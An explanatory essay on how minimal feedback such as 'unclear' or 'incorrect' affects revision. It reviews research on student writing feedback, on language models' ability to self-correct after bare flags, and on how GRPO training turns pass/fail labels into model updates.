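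For the Japanese students' word order errors, however, the kind of mark made a large difference. At the start of the course, underlining alone helped little, but when the code "WO" was added, students corrected these errors more successfully than any other type. They could evidently rearrange the words once they knew the order was wrong. By the end of the course, they could fix many of these errors without the code. Neither underlines nor codes helped much with verb patterns, such as which verbs need an object, and the students made no progress with those marks over the semester. Mann and Fujieda describe such patterns as often idiomatic, so a student who hasn't met the right pattern can't work it out.

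Naming the error doesn't supply missing knowledge either. In Foin and Lange's example, a student who has never learned the present perfect (the tense of "they have entered") gains nothing from an underline, the code "vt" or even a note that the verb should be in the present perfect. Nott likewise expects merely indicating an error to make little difference to future work if the error comes from an incomplete grasp of the grammar. Memory researchers have found that people also need the answer to correct an error about a fact. On short-answer tests, telling people that an answer is incorrect does not improve their performance on later tests, according to Marsh, Lozito and colleagues (2012), in *Using verification feedback to correct errors made on a multiple-choice test*.

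A bare mark therefore helps with errors that writers can already correct once they look at them. Writers still have to learn to notice those errors themselves, and marks seem to teach this slowly. Over a semester of coded marks and lessons, Mann and Fujieda's students made up 56% of the points they had been missing when errors were underlined, but only 15% when they had to find the errors themselves.

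## Why "unclear" is harder to act on than a marked spelling error

A student who finds "recieve" underlined can correct it with a dictionary, because the spelling is the same for every reader. "Unclear" means that one reader couldn't work out the meaning from the words on the page and what they already knew. The writer doesn't know what that reader knew and has to guess which knowledge was missing.

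Rereading the sentence doesn't help the writer much. The writer remembers what it was supposed to mean and, like an annotator who has already seen the source, fills in whatever the text leaves out.

Suppose an overseer marks sentence 17 of the drug report, "The drug works better in older patients", as "unclear" instead of "unsupported". A doctor who wrote the sentence with one trial in mind knows that "older" meant over 65, that "better" meant fewer strokes, and that the comparison was with younger patients. The doctor remembers all of this at every rereading, so the sentence looks complete. Any of the three may have confused the overseer.

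The same problem returns after the revision. The doctor can check a corrected spelling in a dictionary, but both versions of sentence 17 are clear to the doctor, so only another reader can tell whether the change helped.

Writers can also misjudge why a passage is unclear. Nelson and Schunn (2009), in *The nature of feedback*, imagine a writer who hears that a description of E = mc² is unclear. The writer may decide that the physics is difficult, which is true, and leave the description alone. Nelson and Schunn think a suggested alternative wording would help the writer see what the first version lacked.

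### Four meanings of "lacked flow"

Alice Stinetorf helps students with their writing at the University of Southampton. In *When essay feedback does more harm than good* (Times Higher Education, 2025), she describes four students whose instructors all said their writing "lacked flow", and compares what each student thought this meant with what was actually wrong.

| Student | The student's guess | The actual problem |
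|---|---|---|
| Charli | Overall structure | Long, winding sentences |
| Xavier | Grammar or wording | The logical progression of the main argument |
| Dominic | Points in a poor order | No topic or transition sentences |
| Francine | Too few linking words and phrases | Grammar bad enough to disrupt reading |

These were sensible guesses. Xavier's guess would have been right for Francine's essay, and Dominic's guess was close to what was wrong with Xavier's essay. But each fault needs a different repair, and the wrong repair can make an essay worse. If Francine adds "moreover" and "consequently" to sentences that are already ungrammatical, she makes them longer and probably no easier to read.

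Stinetorf picked these cases to make her point, and students who guess correctly have less reason to visit a writing tutor, so we can't use four failures out of four to estimate how often students guess wrong. The cases do show that one common phrase can stand for at least four faults. If the four were equally likely, the instructor could have identified each student's fault with 2 more bits, by choosing from a list of four.

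Stinetorf advises teachers to ask whether they could highlight what they are naming. A teacher can highlight a topic sentence but not "flow". A fellow writing tutor, commenting on the article, agreed but added that some teachers can tell that a passage isn't working but not why. The tutor thought these teachers could acceptably write "doesn't flow" if they also sent the student to someone who could diagnose the problem. Similarly, an overseer who gives a vague flag may be honestly reporting everything they know.

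### What goes with understanding a comment

Nelson and Schunn studied which comments writers act on, using a history course at the University of Pittsburgh in which students anonymously reviewed each other's essays. They split the reviews of 24 essays into 1,073 segments, each about a single topic. Coders then compared the first and second drafts to see which criticisms and suggestions had led to changes. They also used the writers' comments on the reviews to judge whether the writer had understood each criticism and agreed with it.

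Writers acted on 69% of the comments when they understood the problem and on 46% when they didn't. Several features of a comment were associated with how well writers understood the problem.

| Feature | Understood the problem, with the feature | Understood the problem, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the problem or solution | 83% | 59% |
| Suggested solution | 82% | 68% |
| Summary of the essay | 100% | 84% |
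| Explanation of the problem | 62% | 79% |

The summary figures are for whole reviews, and the others are for single comments. The result for solutions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A reader's summary shows the writer what the reader took the text to mean, which the word "unclear" doesn't, though a summary doesn't describe a fault. Nelson and Schunn give the example of a reviewer who complains that some of a paper's hypotheses don't predict a direction. The writer checks them, finds a direction in every one and is baffled. A summary might show that the reviewer had mistaken some other statement for a hypothesis.

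Marking where a problem occurs also helps the writer find it. A writer told only about "problematic transitions" may check the first few, find nothing wrong and stop before reaching the bad ones.

Surprisingly, explanations went with worse understanding. Nelson and Schunn suspect that students are not good at explaining problems to each other. They cite a study in which tenth-graders revised less well after lengthy explanations from classmates, whereas adult migrants in another study wrote better after five-minute meetings with an instructor. Reviewers may also have saved their explanations for the problems that were hardest to understand, which would make the explanations look harmful even if they helped a little.

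Nelson and Schunn treat understanding as a mediator, a step through which other features influence revision. Location fits this idea, since writers understood criticisms much better when they included a location, but revised at almost the same rate with one (55%) as without (54%). Agreement with the criticism was not a significant mediator. But Nelson and Schunn could not formally test mediation because too few writers had commented on their reviews, and their comparison for agreement included only 22 criticisms that writers had rejected.

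With more data, *From feedback to revisions* (Wu and Schunn, 2020) found that agreement matters as well. It studied 185 American high school students and had usable responses to 1,550 comments that described a problem. The odds of a revision (the chance that the writer made it divided by the chance that the writer didn't) were 3.8 times as high when the writer understood the problem, and 3.6 times as high when the writer agreed that it was one. Few writers would dispute a marked misspelling, but a writer who finds a sentence clear has an obvious reason to disagree with "unclear".

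Specific solutions were again associated with better understanding, but general suggestions were not. "Add more evidence" is a general suggestion, and a specific solution would name the evidence to add. Explanations had no clear relation to understanding this time, so the link to worse understanding that Nelson and Schunn found may have been specific to their course. The odds of a revision were 1.8 times as high when a comment included an explanation. Wu and Schunn suggest that an explanation may make a comment easier to remember when the student revises.

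Patchan, Schunn and Correnti (2016) analysed more than 7,500 comments to 189 writers, looking at whether the writers revised and whether the revisions improved their papers. Writers were less likely to act on comments about higher-level problems with the prose, but when they did, the revision was more likely to improve the paper. They were more likely to act on comments that gave a location, but those revisions were less likely to help. Perhaps a located comment encourages a small local change even when the problem is spread across a page. "Unclear" often concerns higher-level problems, so writers may be neglecting some of the comments that would improve their papers most.

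Patchan and colleagues also found that including a solution in a comment made writers less likely to revise. In Nelson and Schunn's earlier data, writers acted on 58% of comments with a solution and 48% of those without. Of the ten features they tested for a direct link with revision, this was the only one with a significant result. That may have been luck, because ten independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time even if none of the features made a difference.

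### What these studies can't show

In all these studies, the reviewers chose what to write. A reviewer can easily point to where a quotation is missing, but not to where an argument is muddled, and a missing quotation is easier to understand with or without the location. The studies therefore can't show that adding a location to a vague comment would make it clearer. To test that, researchers would have to give writers the same comment on the same essay and randomly choose which of them also get the location.

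Nelson and Schunn, like Wu and Schunn, counted a writer as understanding a comment unless the writer's reply showed otherwise. Charli, who was sure that "lacked flow" referred to her structure, could easily have counted as understanding the comment if she had replied "Thanks, I'll reorganise it". Under this kind of coding, the high school students were counted as understanding the problem in 93% of cases, but some of them had probably misread the comment without knowing it.

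Two studies left the vaguest comments out of their analysis of revisions because coders couldn't tell whether the writer had acted on them. Nelson and Schunn excluded 18 segments for this reason, including a complaint that the paper's logic "seems to get lost in some of the ideas". Wu and Schunn excluded 12% of the comments that called for a revision. These comments are the most like a bare "unclear", and if two trained coders can't tell what would count as acting on them, we can hardly expect the writer to know.

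### Comments that are easy to follow may teach less

Students can carry out a specific suggestion without understanding the problem behind it. Wu and Schunn (2023), in *Passive, active, and constructive engagement with peer feedback*, followed 367 students at five American high schools from one writing assignment to a second. Students who revised after receiving explanations tended to improve on the second assignment. Neither carrying out specific suggestions nor receiving comments without revising was associated with learning.

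Wu and Schunn explain this by what the comment leaves the student to work out. A student who is told "the second example doesn't support your claim, because it is about a different war" still has to find a fix, which means thinking about how examples support claims. The comment "replace the second example with the 1898 treaty" supplies the fix, so the student can make the change without that thinking.

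An explanation gives the student a diagnosis to start from, while a bare "unclear" leaves the student to work out everything and does not necessarily teach more as a result. Stinetorf's four students had no diagnosis and put their effort into the wrong problem. The study comparing explanations with suggestions did not test bare flags, and it was again correlational, so more diligent students may have both revised more and learned more. It still gives a reason not to judge comments only by how readily writers follow them.

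### Yes/no answers to better questions

A teacher can be more specific than "unclear" without writing explanations. In *Yes/No/Maybe*, Louw and van Rooy (2010) class circles, exclamation marks and the word "unclear" in the margin as generally unhelpful, but they also know that a teacher with 80 hours of marking won't write a careful note on every paragraph. They proposed a grid of six statements. The teacher circles yes or no beside each, which conveys at most 6 bits per paragraph. One statement is "This paragraph deals with one main idea only", and others cover whether evidence supports the main idea and whether the sentences follow each other logically.

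They tested the grid on first-year students at North-West University in South Africa, who each wrote two paragraphs, one for and one against a proposition. One class received ordinary handwritten comments, a second received one grid for the whole assignment, and a third received a separate grid for each paragraph. All the students then revised their work. Four markers used the same six statements to judge 45 of the assignments before and after revision, without knowing which version was which or what feedback the student had received.

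| Feedback | Changed from "no" to "yes" | Changed from "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten comments | 66 of 179 (37%) | 49 of 247 (20%) |
| One grid for the assignment | 126 of 295 (43%) | 101 of 569 (18%) |
| One grid per paragraph | 104 of 236 (44%) | 55 of 628 (9%) |

The three classes repaired faults at similar rates, with no statistically significant differences. They differed much more in how often they introduced new faults, which cancelled most of the gains in the first two classes. Only the class with a grid for each paragraph made a statistically significant improvement overall, from an average of 4.36 "yes" answers out of 6 to 4.70.

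The "yes" answers may have been as useful as the "no" answers. A student who learns that a paragraph has one main idea and a logical order, but no evidence, knows what to add and what to leave alone, while one who learns only that it is "unclear" has to suspect every part. Louw and van Rooy offer a similar explanation for the poor results of the single grid. Students who knew the general fault but not which paragraph had it looked for something to improve, and sometimes changed a sound passage and missed the faulty one.

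The experiment was small, though, and the comparison wasn't entirely fair. Each class had its own lecturer, only nine of the 45 assignments came from the class with handwritten comments, and the class with separate grids wrote better paragraphs to begin with. A clearly good paragraph is less likely to lose a marker's approval on a second reading, whatever feedback its writer had. The markers also judged the revisions by the same six statements that two of the classes had already seen. The test for spoiled features probably overstated how certain the difference is, because it treated the markers' 1,444 "yes" answers on the first drafts as independent, although they came from only 45 assignments.

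The handwritten comments weren't bare "unclear" marks either. Louw and van Rooy note that the markers took care to write clearly. If the advantage of the grid is real, a few well-chosen yes/no answers about a particular paragraph can improve a revision more than comments in a teacher's own words, mostly by preserving what already works.

### Listeners who say "what?"

People often respond to an even barer signal in conversation. A listener says "what?" or looks puzzled, and the speaker tries again. The speaker gets no more explanation than a student who finds "unclear" in the margin, but has an easier task because the signal comes right after the trouble, so it usually concerns the last thing said, and the speaker finds out at once whether the second attempt worked.

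Suppose a listener could have missed any one of four things in a sentence, and each new attempt by the speaker supplies one of them. The speaker needs at most four attempts, which might take half a minute. A student with the same four possibilities to try who submits a draft every two weeks could need two months.

"What?" is more ambiguous than a specific question. If a doctor tells a colleague that a drug works better in older patients and the colleague says "What?", the doctor can't tell whether the colleague misheard or didn't understand. Repeating the sentence more loudly helps only if the colleague misheard. If the colleague instead asks "Older than what?", the doctor knows that the colleague heard the sentence and followed it as far as "older", and so knows which part to clarify and which parts to leave alone.

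Very simple signals from readers can also improve a writer's later work. In Traxler and Gernsbacher's *Improving written communication through minimal feedback* (1992), writers described sets of figures, and some received minimal feedback on their descriptions. When all the writers then described a new set, those who had received feedback wrote better descriptions. Traxler and Gernsbacher concluded that even minimal feedback helps writers picture how readers interpret their texts.

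This is carry-over from a signal with almost no explanation, so it is stronger evidence for bare flags than most of the research on essays. But the task made carry-over easy, because the second set of figures called for the same kind of description as the first. A description also has a plain purpose, which is to show the reader what the figure looks like. A writer whose description fails can usually think of another, perhaps by comparing the shape to a sailing boat instead of listing its triangles. Charli, by contrast, would have to apply whatever she learned from "lacked flow" to an essay on a different subject, with different faults, and perhaps for an instructor who means something else by "flow".

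A bare "unclear" works when the writer can guess what the reader doesn't know and can easily reword the text. If a doctor writes "take PRN" on a patient's instructions and hears that the patient doesn't understand, the doctor knows that patients don't learn medical abbreviations and can write "take it when you need it" instead.

If a pharmacist returns the same instructions marked "unclear", replacing PRN with plain wording won't help, because pharmacists know what PRN means. The problem might be the handwriting, a missing dose or the lack of a daily maximum, and the doctor will have to ring up and ask. In other cases the doctor knows what is missing but can't supply it. A patient puzzled by "this halves your relative risk" probably doesn't know what a relative risk is, and a second "unclear" won't help a doctor who has never found a good way to explain it.

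## What a language model does when told only that something is wrong

A language model usually cannot ask what was wrong, so it has to revise using only its earlier answer and the mark. In a typical experiment, software shows the model a question, the model's wrong answer and a line such as "The answer is wrong!" The model then answers again, with its weights unchanged.

A model's second answer may be better than its first by chance, even if the flag didn't help. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts.

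The overseer may also be the reason a model's answers improve. If a model guesses at random on a question with four options, each guess has a 25% chance of being right. But if an overseer stops it at the first right guess, it finishes on the right answer within ten guesses 94% of the time.

### Controls for luck and stopping

Researchers can measure luck by giving the model the same number of fresh attempts without showing it an earlier answer or flag. They can measure the effect of stopping by removing the overseer's verdicts, so that the model must also review its right answers and decide whether to keep them. The effect of the flag is harder to isolate, because a model that revises also sees its earlier answer. *DeFAb* (2026), a dataset for testing scientific reasoning, describes a suitable comparison in which two groups each make a proposal and one revision, with the same rule for choosing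 the final answer, but only one group receives feedback.

The warning about stopping comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which re-examined methods in which a model reviews its own answer and then answers again. Earlier experiments had used the known correct answers to decide when to stop. Under that condition, review raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics and from 75.8% to 89.7% on common-sense questions. When Huang and colleagues stopped using the correct answers this way, the model scored 74.7% and 41.8% after two rounds of review. On the mathematics problems, it usually kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one.

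An overseer who can recognise right answers is still useful, because those answers then stay as they are. But this benefit comes from the overseer's knowledge and doesn't show that the model can use a flag on a wrong answer.

Early experiments suggested that GPT-4 couldn't do much when told only that something was wrong. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) tested it on graph colouring, a puzzle in which linked points must have different colours, with a program to check each solution. The content of the feedback made no important difference. The model did just as well when it produced many answers and the checker picked out a correct one. Stechly (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, added two more kinds of puzzle and found that simply asking again, with a reliable checker, kept most of the benefit of more elaborate feedback.

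*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separates the causes more cleanly, using small programming models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The models tried again after real feedback from running the failed program, after placebo feedback, or from a fresh start. Real feedback beat the placebo by at most 2.6 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The two smaller models did 6.1 and 6.9 points worse when shown their failed program with placebo feedback than when starting fresh, perhaps because the old program made similar programs more likely. For models this small, deleting the wrong answer and asking again seems at least as good as flagging it, and it used less compute.

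### Questions that a model kept failing

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Critique-GRPO training method, tested feedback on questions that a model had repeatedly got wrong. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 4,000 mathematics problems using right-or-wrong rewards. The trained model then attempted each problem four times and got 29.07% of the problems wrong every time. The researchers showed the model each of these wrong attempts with a comment and asked it to revise.

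The least detailed comment was "The generated solution is incorrect." Another version added the correct final answer. In the most detailed version, OpenAI's GPT-4o critiqued the attempt step by step. A problem counted as rescued if at least one revision was correct.

| Model after training | Problems failed four times | Rescued by "incorrect" | Rescued with right answer added | Rescued by critique |
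|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.07% | 7.05% | 6.88% | 55.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.18% | 11.21% | 12.23% | 66.96% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 3.75% | 8.67% | 10.67% | 20.00% |

Zhang and colleagues take the 7.05% as a sign that a bare flag can help a little. However, they had no comparison group of fresh attempts, so luck could account for the whole figure. If the model solves a problem once in 50 attempts on average, it will fail four times in a row 92% of the time, so the problem will probably end up among the failures. Four fresh attempts would then solve it 8% of the time.

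Strangely, fewer than 2% of the model's revisions were right when the feedback included the right answer, even though the automatic check looked only at the final answer and the model could have passed by copying the answer it was given. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an answer without reasoning gives a model little guidance. It's also possible that this model barely responded to short comments of any kind. If so, the 7.05% is a poor guide to what a more responsive model could do with a bare flag.

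Luck can't explain the much higher rate for critiques. GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 60.06% of the wrong attempts, although 95.10% of the failed problems got at least one. But a critique could also include the solution. The paper's sample critique describes the correct approach and ends with the right answer, 7/25. The 55.37% may therefore partly measure how well the model can follow a correction from GPT-4o.

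Zhang and colleagues also used the comments during training. Whenever all of the model's attempts at a problem failed, it revised them using a comment and was trained on a mixture of first attempts and revisions. They then tested the trained models without comments on eight benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, average score | Qwen3-8B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only, better of two methods | 42.66% | 64.46% |
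| Rewards and "incorrect" | 44.62% | 66.03% |
| Rewards and "incorrect" with right answer | 45.30% | 66.29% |
| Rewards and critique | 47.08% | 68.26% |

The bare flag, a seven-token comment, produced a little over 40% of the gain that the critiques did, but much of the flag's gain probably came from other changes to the training. Zhang and colleagues tested these changes by adding them one at a time while training with critiques. Learning from a randomly chosen revision raised the average by only 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to correct revisions that the model had considered unlikely added 3.1. They didn't repeat this breakdown for the bare flag, but they used the same training method with it.

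The content of the comments did matter, since performance fell when the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the feedback. But more detail wasn't always better. Critiques of about 2,079 tokens gave a lower average (46.00%) than critiques of about 683 tokens.

### The same wrong answer five times

Many models repeat an answer after being told only that it is incorrect, even though that is enough to rule the answer out. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving it one attempt at each question. They then looked at questions it failed five times in a row. In about 70% of these cases, it had given the same wrong answer all five times.

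Such training tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few answers. If q(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, the chance that two independent attempts produce the same answer is

C = Σ q(y)²

where the sum runs over all possible answers. A model that is equally likely to give any of four answers has a 25% chance of repeating itself. If it gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance rises to 82%. Liu and colleagues prove that C is at least 2^(−H), where H is the entropy of the model's answers in bits, so a model with less varied answers has to repeat itself more. This applies to independent attempts. A model that can see its flagged answers could avoid them, but it has to learn to do so.

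Larger models have the same problem. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models including Llama 4 and Claude 3.7 up to ten rounds of feedback. On four-option questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options, even though eliminating each flagged option would have guaranteed the right answer by the fourth attempt.

Software can eliminate failed answers for the models. Jiang and colleagues had two Llama models generate 25 answers in each round, discarded any that had already failed, and picked one of the rest at random. They also made the models' word choices more random from round to round. The extra randomness alone helped very little, but adding the elimination step brought substantial gains. An overseer's bare flag can therefore be useful even when the model doesn't respond to it, as long as another part of the system records what the overseer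 rejected.

### Training on "try again"

Liu and colleagues trained models to use the flag themselves. After each wrong answer, the software added "Try Again" to the conversation, and the model could make up to five attempts in the main experiments. A right answer ended the exercise, so "Try Again" meant the same as "incorrect". The reward was

R = γᵗ − λ(1 − E/T)

where t is the attempt on which the model succeeded, T is the number of attempts it made and E is the number of different answers among them. The first term is zero if the model never succeeds.

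The factor γ is below 1, so the reward shrinks with each attempt. At γ = 0.5, a right answer earns 0.5 on the first attempt, 0.25 on the second and 0.125 on the third. This decay reduced the number of attempts by roughly 10% without lowering the success rate. The other term penalises repetition, and λ sets how heavily. The penalty is 0.8λ for five identical wrong answers and zero for five different ones. During training, the share of answers that weren't repeats rose from 80% to over 90%.

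Liu and colleagues report that models trained with several attempts per question had up to 14% higher success within five attempts than models trained with one. On the mathematics problems in their main comparison, a model with 3 billion weights succeeded 88.5% of the time, up from 79.7% with single-attempt training. The single-attempt model was also given five independent attempts, and either model needed only one right answer, so extra attempts and stopping at a right answer can't explain the difference.

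The new training might simply have made the model better at mathematics, since its first attempts also improved. A comparison with blank prompts is stronger evidence that the flag mattered. Models trained over five attempts with the feedback line did over 8% better at their peak than models given a blank in its place. The line's wording made little difference. All the models were small, with at most 7 billion weights.

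Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, had already achieved a similar effect without a decay or a repetition penalty. They told a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights how many attempts it had, from one to five. After a wrong answer, the software added "Your previous answer is wrong. Try alternatives and refine your answer." The model earned 1 point for a correct answer on any attempt and lost half a point for a wrong answer in the correct format.

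A second attempt raised this model's score from 45.6% to 52.5%, so it fixed about one in eight of its failures. A model trained with single attempts went from 42.3% to 43.2%, fixing about one in 60. Both models received the same flag in the test, so training affected how much they gained from another attempt. But Chung and colleagues didn't compare revisions with fresh attempts, so the training may have taught the model to work out what went wrong or may only have made its answers more varied.

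### When more specific feedback helps

Bigger and newer models can do more with feedback, but how much they gain depends on what the feedback contains. Jiang and colleagues compared "The answer is wrong!" with critiques from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that had the right answers. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% after ten rounds with the critiques, 26.7 percentage points higher than with the bare flag. The software masked any final answer it found in the critiques, though intermediate steps could remain.

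Even with good critiques, models stopped improving before solving everything the feedback should have let them solve. For the two Claude 3.7 models, at least 62.8% of the remaining failures on each of four tests came from not following clear and accurate feedback, according to an automatic classifier that agreed with human reviewers 96% of the time. Jiang and colleagues couldn't find the cause. They checked whether models resisted feedback more when they were confident, knew the topic well or faced problems with more steps, and found no clear link.

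*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and included a comparison with fresh attempts, which many earlier studies lack. Its programming experiments allowed five attempts. With a bare flag, the model learned only that its code had failed hidden tests, while with detailed feedback it saw up to two of the failed tests. These are the results on HumanEval Pro, a set of Python problems.

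| Model | Five fresh attempts | Bare flag after each failure | Failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Sonnet gained 26 points from revising with a bare flag, and 17 points on a second set of Python problems. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet could work out for itself why its code had failed. They had no placebo group, so some of the gain might have come from Sonnet seeing its earlier attempts rather than from the flag. Qwen gained nothing on this test, although it had done almost as well as Sonnet with fresh attempts.

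The bare flag helped much less on tasks that needed specialist knowledge, where a grader checked each answer against a list of requirements hidden from the model. Yen and colleagues tested five models and counted how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt were met in the best later one.

| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 36.5% |
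| Earlier answers and a bare flag | 34.4% |
| Critique from a model without the requirements | 36.8% |
| Critique from a model with the requirements | 73.8% |

These five models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, but not Sonnet, and the bare flag didn't noticeably help Opus or GPT-5.2. Critiques that didn't draw on the requirements were also no better than chance, so written comments have no advantage if the critic doesn't know what the overseer wants. A model can check its code against the problem statement, but when it fails an unstated requirement, it can't work out what the requirement was from the flag alone.

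Some models fail even when the feedback contains what they need. In one faulty programming task, the tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`, a name that wasn't in the instructions. The detailed feedback included the name, which a bare flag couldn't have done. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt, but Qwen kept the old name through all five attempts, and three of its four revisions were exact copies of its first answer. Across the programming tests, 48% of Qwen's revisions were unchanged, compared with 6% of DeepSeek's and none of Sonnet's or Gemini's.

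Yen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 842 revisions made after specific feedback. It judged that 22% met none of the requests in the feedback, 34% met some and 44% met all. Revisions that met every request still often failed, because they broke something that had been right.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to write a podcast review that met 18 requirements. Its first four attempts failed four, three, two and then one of them. The fifth fixed the remaining failure but broke a requirement that the fourth had met, so GPT-5.2 never produced a fully acceptable review. Small risks add up on tasks like this. If a revision has a 2% chance of breaking each of 18 requirements the text already meets, it will break at least one about 30% of the time.

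A bare flag on a whole report can cause the same problem, because the model doesn't know which of the 40 sentences to leave alone. Marking only sentence 17 might protect the rest, as separate grids for each paragraph seemed to do for the South African students. However, Yen and colleagues' bare flags always applied to the whole answer.

### Flags other than "incorrect"

In these experiments, every bare flag meant that an answer was wrong or had failed a set of requirements. None was the single word "unclear" or "unsupported", so the results may not apply to those labels.

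A direct test could use reports with known faults, like the drug report. One group of models would revise the report with "unsupported" marked beside sentence 17, another would revise it after a neutral request, and a third would write a new report. Graders who didn't know which group produced each report would then check whether its claims about older patients were supported and whether its other claims were still sound.

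The graders would need to check the fault itself, because general preferences can be misleading. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) looked at cases where revising an answer with a user's feedback had fixed the problem and revising it without the feedback had not. The researchers then revised the unfixed answer again, either with the feedback or without it. The study's judge preferred the answer revised both times without the feedback. Revising without feedback tends to improve style more broadly, which may have outweighed the user's complaint.

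"Unsupported" might work like the flag on Sonnet's code if the model has the source. The model could reread the trial, notice that the results aren't broken down by age, and remove the comparison. "Unclear" is probably closer to the hidden requirements, because only the reader has the missing information.

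## How a single label changes a model's weights

When developers train a model on an overseer's flags, software gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it is flagged. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the most widely used algorithms for learning from such rewards. GRPO compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task.

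Suppose a model writes the drug report eight times. The overseer passes two and flags the other six as "contains an unsupported claim". The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward to get the advantages, then divides them by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.43 here.

| | Passing reports | Flagged reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 6 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
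| Advantage before scaling | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Advantage after scaling | +1.73 | −0.58 |

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The update slightly raises the probability of every token in the two passing reports, given the text before it, and slightly lowers the probability of every token in the six flagged reports.

Each update changes the model only slightly. A simplified model might have one adjustable number, which controls whether it writes sentence 17 as a confident comparison or a cautious one. Suppose it writes the cautious version 25% of the time, so two of the eight reports pass. If the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) is 0.1, one update raises the 25% to about 25.8%. On average, the model would need more than 70 updates to reach 90%.

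Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a simple formula for the update when k of N attempts pass:

update = (√(k(N − k)) / N) × (s₊ − s₋)

Here s₊ is the average of the weight changes that would make each passing attempt more likely, and s₋ is the same average for the flagged attempts. The factor in front, which sets the strength of the update, is 0.5 when four of eight attempts pass, 0.43 when two pass and 0.33 when one does. The formula leaves out GRPO's safeguards against large changes.

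Under GRPO, one success in eight attempts gives an update 66% as strong as an even split does. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, which squares that fraction to give 44%. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of training on 6,000 problems, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 88%. In a language model, learning one problem can help or harm another, but their simulated model excluded this effect because it had a separate adjustable number for each problem.

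### One number for forty sentences

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this for rewards that depend only on the finished answer. If one good step in the middle makes an attempt succeed, GRPO reinforces the preamble and filler as strongly as that step. In a flagged 40-sentence report where only sentence 17 is faulty, GRPO also lowers the probability of the other 39 sentences.

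Comparing reports within the group removes some of this unfairness. Suppose all eight reports open with the same sentence about the size of the trial. That sentence gains 0.75 from each of the two passing reports and loses 0.25 from each of the six flagged ones, for a total of zero. But a sound sentence that happens to appear in four flagged reports and no passing ones loses 1.0 in total.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) analyses this as noise. It treats an attempt's advantage as the sum of contributions from all its tokens, so the update to each token depends partly on its own contribution and partly on the other tokens' contributions. If the report's 40 sentences contributed equally and independently, each sentence's contribution would explain only a fortieth of the variance in the advantage it received.

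Such accidents tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a regular link between a sound sentence and a faulty one doesn't. If the reports that contain the model's unsupported comparison usually also mention side effects in older patients, training will discourage both. The algorithm can separate them only when the model writes some reports that contain one without the other.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how penalties on failed attempts affect correct ones. Small models attempted each mathematics question eight times. After each question, the researchers applied one GRPO update, measured how it changed the likelihood of the model's own correct answers, and reset the model. Many correct answers became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. In the worst cases, the failed attempts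 were often nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format, so the penalties also fell on reasoning that the correct attempts shared.

When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties and only encouraged correct attempts, the likelihood of correct answers rose several times as much on many questions. But a model trained this way did 1.3% worse on average than with ordinary GRPO, so the penalties were useful overall. The researchers got better results by weakening the penalties only on the tokens that most reduced the likelihood of correct answers.

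### When a label changes nothing

As described earlier, a group teaches the model nothing if the overseer passes every attempt or flags every one. Suppose each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts pass with probability p^N, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that a group produces no update is

p^N + (1 − p)^N

| Chance that an attempt passes | No update, 8 attempts | No update, 16 attempts | No update, 64 attempts |
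|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The figures are the same for a model that nearly always succeeds, so a 95% pass rate also leaves 66% of groups of eight without an update. When the pass rate is below 8.3%, or about one attempt in 12, more than half of such groups produce no update.

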